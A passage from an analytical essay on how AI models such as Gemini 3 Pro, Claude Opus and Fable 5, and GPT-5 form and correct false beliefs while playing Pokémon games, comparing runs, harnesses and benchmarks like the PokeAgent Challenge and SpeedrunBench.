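Zhang made a cleaner comparison in late 2025, when he raced two Gemini models through the same game on his stream. His *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes the race. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's summary, *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro collected all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four badges.

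Even so, the stronger model lost hours to an assumption it could have tested in seconds. Players tune the radio in Pokémon Crystal with Up and Down, but Gemini 3 Pro assumed it worked with Left and Right and got into a loop. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that the model often formed hypotheses without checking them and overlooked information about puzzles that characters in the game would have given it.

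Gemini 3 Pro also escaped a loop in a way that few of the earlier accounts describe. In the eighth gym, the player pushes boulders into holes. The data that the harness read from the game's memory didn't show which boulders had fallen, and Gemini 3 Pro kept trying to solve a puzzle it had already solved. Eventually it saw the fallen boulders in the screenshot and moved on. Unlike Claude 3.7, which rejected correct data about its location in Cerulean City, Gemini 3 Pro was right to trust the screenshot over incomplete data, which takes better vision and judgement.

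As in the second run through Blue, Zhang told the model to distrust what it had learned in training. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, an online discussion that alphabetting opened, readers quote Zhang on the effect of this instruction. The model had trouble with a shutter puzzle in the game, but when Zhang asked about the puzzle in a separate chat, it gave the right solution "significantly more often than not".

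Zhang took this as evidence that the instruction can suppress correct knowledge, as Google had suspected after the run on Blue. His evidence is stronger than Google's because he checked that the model had the knowledge. But a model asked about the puzzle in a chat is told which puzzle it is, while in the game it has to recognise the puzzle and then carry out the solution. Testing the puzzle in the game with and without the instruction would show whether the instruction or one of these extra steps was responsible. One reader suggested rearranging the switches instead, so that the remembered answer would be wrong.

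Each model ran the race only once, and another reader noted that Zhang himself warns about chance. Two readers also suspected that Google had trained the newer model on Pokémon, or on descriptions of where its predecessor failed. They offered no evidence, but this would be hard to rule out. Viewers of the Claude stream raised the same question about Opus 4.7.

Better memory of the game could explain part of the progress, even without special training. Early on, Gemini got out of Cerulean City because it remembered that a tree on the east side blocks the exit, and later Claude models also knew this. A model that remembers more correct facts about Pokémon Red has to guess less, but it may be no better at dropping a guess that turns out to be wrong.

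Gemini has also finished Pokémon with less and less help. By about March 2026 it had beaten Blue without the map, the ready-made pathfinding agent or the boulder agent that Zhang built in 2025, though it could still write its own programs to find paths. This supports Mills more directly than the race does, because the software shrank as the models improved.

### OpenAI's models

*Research Notes* gives the only detailed account of false beliefs in an OpenAI model, o3, and there is little on later OpenAI models.

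GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps in August 2025. GPT-5.1 later finished Crystal in 9,454 turns, with a map that filled in as it explored. Any false beliefs in these runs must have been fairly short-lived, because the runs themselves were short. Opus 4.5 spent more than 7,000 steps walking around Erika's gym, which is longer than GPT-5's entire Red run. But a step in one harness can contain many more button presses than a step in another, and the published totals don't show what GPT-5 believed.

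### The same model in different harnesses

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the model from those of the harness. They described each system by what it shows the model of the game, which tools it offers, how it stores memory, what feedback it gives and whether anyone has trained the model further. They then had several models play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader in the same harness. They also put models into harnesses built for programming, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

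Models did badly in the programming harnesses. They often made false assumptions about how far they had got in the game and struggled to work out where they were in the sequence of goals. The researchers blame poor long-term memory and plans without enough detail. The same kind of error sent Claude 3.7 back and forth outside Mt. Moon. Models from the same companies reached the gym leader with the researchers' own harness, which includes a helper agent to verify objectives.

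This is the best evidence against a strong reading of Mills. If false beliefs about progress depended only on the model, changing the harness would not affect them. The researchers say these errors were frequent but don't count them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The paper also describes how different families of models tend to fail:

- Claude models showed "memory corruption cascades", in which false information entered the context and they followed wrong paths for a long time.
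- Gemini models went back and forth between contradictory goals.
- GPT models stuck to poor plans for hours or days.
- Qwen models kept recalculating and checking basic facts while a battle went on.

The description of Claude fits the blackout strategy well, and the description of Gemini concerns goals. But the researchers give no counts or definitions and don't say which model versions they mean, so the list can't show whether these cascades affect newer Claude models less than older ones.

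If the researchers based their list partly on the public streams, some of these differences between families could come from the harnesses rather than the models. False information could easily build up in Claude's memory files, and Gemini's long list of goals left more room for conflict. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warned against this sort of comparison in 2025, because the two developers built their harnesses independently.

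With the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the gym leader in 6 hours and 25 minutes on its best attempt and 20 hours and 45 minutes on its worst. A newer model that is three times faster in a comparison of single runs might therefore just have been lucky. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the way to Victory Road is more than twice as large, so luck is a less likely explanation there.

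### Claude Fable 5 from screenshots alone

In its 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, which Hu quotes, Anthropic said that earlier Claude models had struggled with Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, but that Fable 5 beat it with a "minimal, vision-only harness".

If the description is complete, Fable 5 played without the critics and automatic maps that other developers used against false beliefs. It must have dropped any false belief that blocked its way, or got past it by luck, using only the screen and its own notes. That would strongly support Mills. But Anthropic did not publish a log or the number of turns or attempts. If Anthropic restarted the game after a run went wrong, the reset would have removed the false notes.

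The choice of game may also have helped, because a model playing FireRed could confuse the two versions as Gemini did over the Tea and still hold a correct belief.

In Hu's partial replication, which has a full log, Fable 5 walked into a ledge on Route 1, looked for and found a gap, and noted that the player can cross ledges only downwards. The note remained through dozens of summaries, and the model never tried to climb a ledge again. It was less consistent about walls and retested some it should have remembered.

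In an earlier run in Hu's harness, a small model running on Hu's own computer wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It then relied on the note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu gave up on the run. A single successful step would have disproved the note. Fable 5 won its first badge in about the same number of turns.

However, the two models had different instructions. Because of that failure, Hu added a paragraph instructing the model to treat its notes as past guesses and, if it has written in them that the game is frozen, to read the screen afresh and take one concrete action. Fable 5 had this paragraph from the start. It is probably also the better model, judging by everything else it did, but these runs don't show how much the paragraph helped. Giving the small model the same instruction would be an easy way to find out.

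The newest results measure only speed. *SpeedrunBench* (October 2026) had four recent models play the start of Pokémon Blue and counted the frames each took to earn the first badge. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140. Kimi K3, an open model, got the Pokédex but never reached Route 2.

Opus 5 took roughly 45 minutes of game time, at about 60 frames a second, while the human record is 11 minutes. All its mistakes together, including any false beliefs, added about 33 minutes compared with an expert. That is far less than the hours o3 and its rivals wasted in the same opening rooms in 2025. But this comparison covers only the easiest part of the game. Opus 4.5 had no trouble there either, and its worst false belief came much later.

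### Formed less often or dropped sooner?

A plain list of errors makes newer models look worse than they are, because they see more of the game and so have more chances to make errors. Claude 3.7, for example, never reached Silph Co., so it could not misjudge an item there. The fairest comparison is between models in the same part of the game.

The accounts of Opus 4.5's run describe nothing like Claude 3.7's blackout strategy in Mt. Moon. In Silph Co., Opus 4.7 gave up on its conveyor belt and came back later, while Opus 4.5 had searched for weeks. Both comparisons suggest that later models lost less time to false beliefs, but they don't show by themselves whether those models formed fewer of them.

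The evidence that newer models form fewer false beliefs is strongest for misread images. Opus 4.5 recognized doors and buildings that earlier models constantly got wrong, and Opus 4.7 could see the switches. But Karten, Grigsby and colleagues cite Zhang's race as evidence that visual errors remained a major cause of failure from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody has shown a decline in wrong guesses about how the game works, such as how to control the radio.

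There is more evidence that newer models drop false beliefs sooner. Hershey reported this for Claude 3.7, and viewers reported it for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Gemini 3 Pro's escape from the boulder puzzle is a documented example. These are still impressions from a few runs, and the weeks in Silph Co. are a large exception.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that a false belief does less harm while it lasts in stronger models. Opus 4.7 got other work done when it left a problem, but it also wasted time on unnecessary trips. The models' growing reliance on their notes could make such beliefs more harmful.

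Cerulean City provides the closest thing to a repeated test. According to a viewer, every Claude model at first mistakes the blue-roofed Pokémon Center there for a shop. Opus 4.7 did too, but it then saw another building with "Mart" on its sign, was briefly confused, looked at a screenshot it had saved, and concluded that the first building was probably the Pokémon Center. It corrected the false belief quickly, but it used a tool that the earlier models lacked, so even this example doesn't show whether Mills was right to put his hopes in the model.
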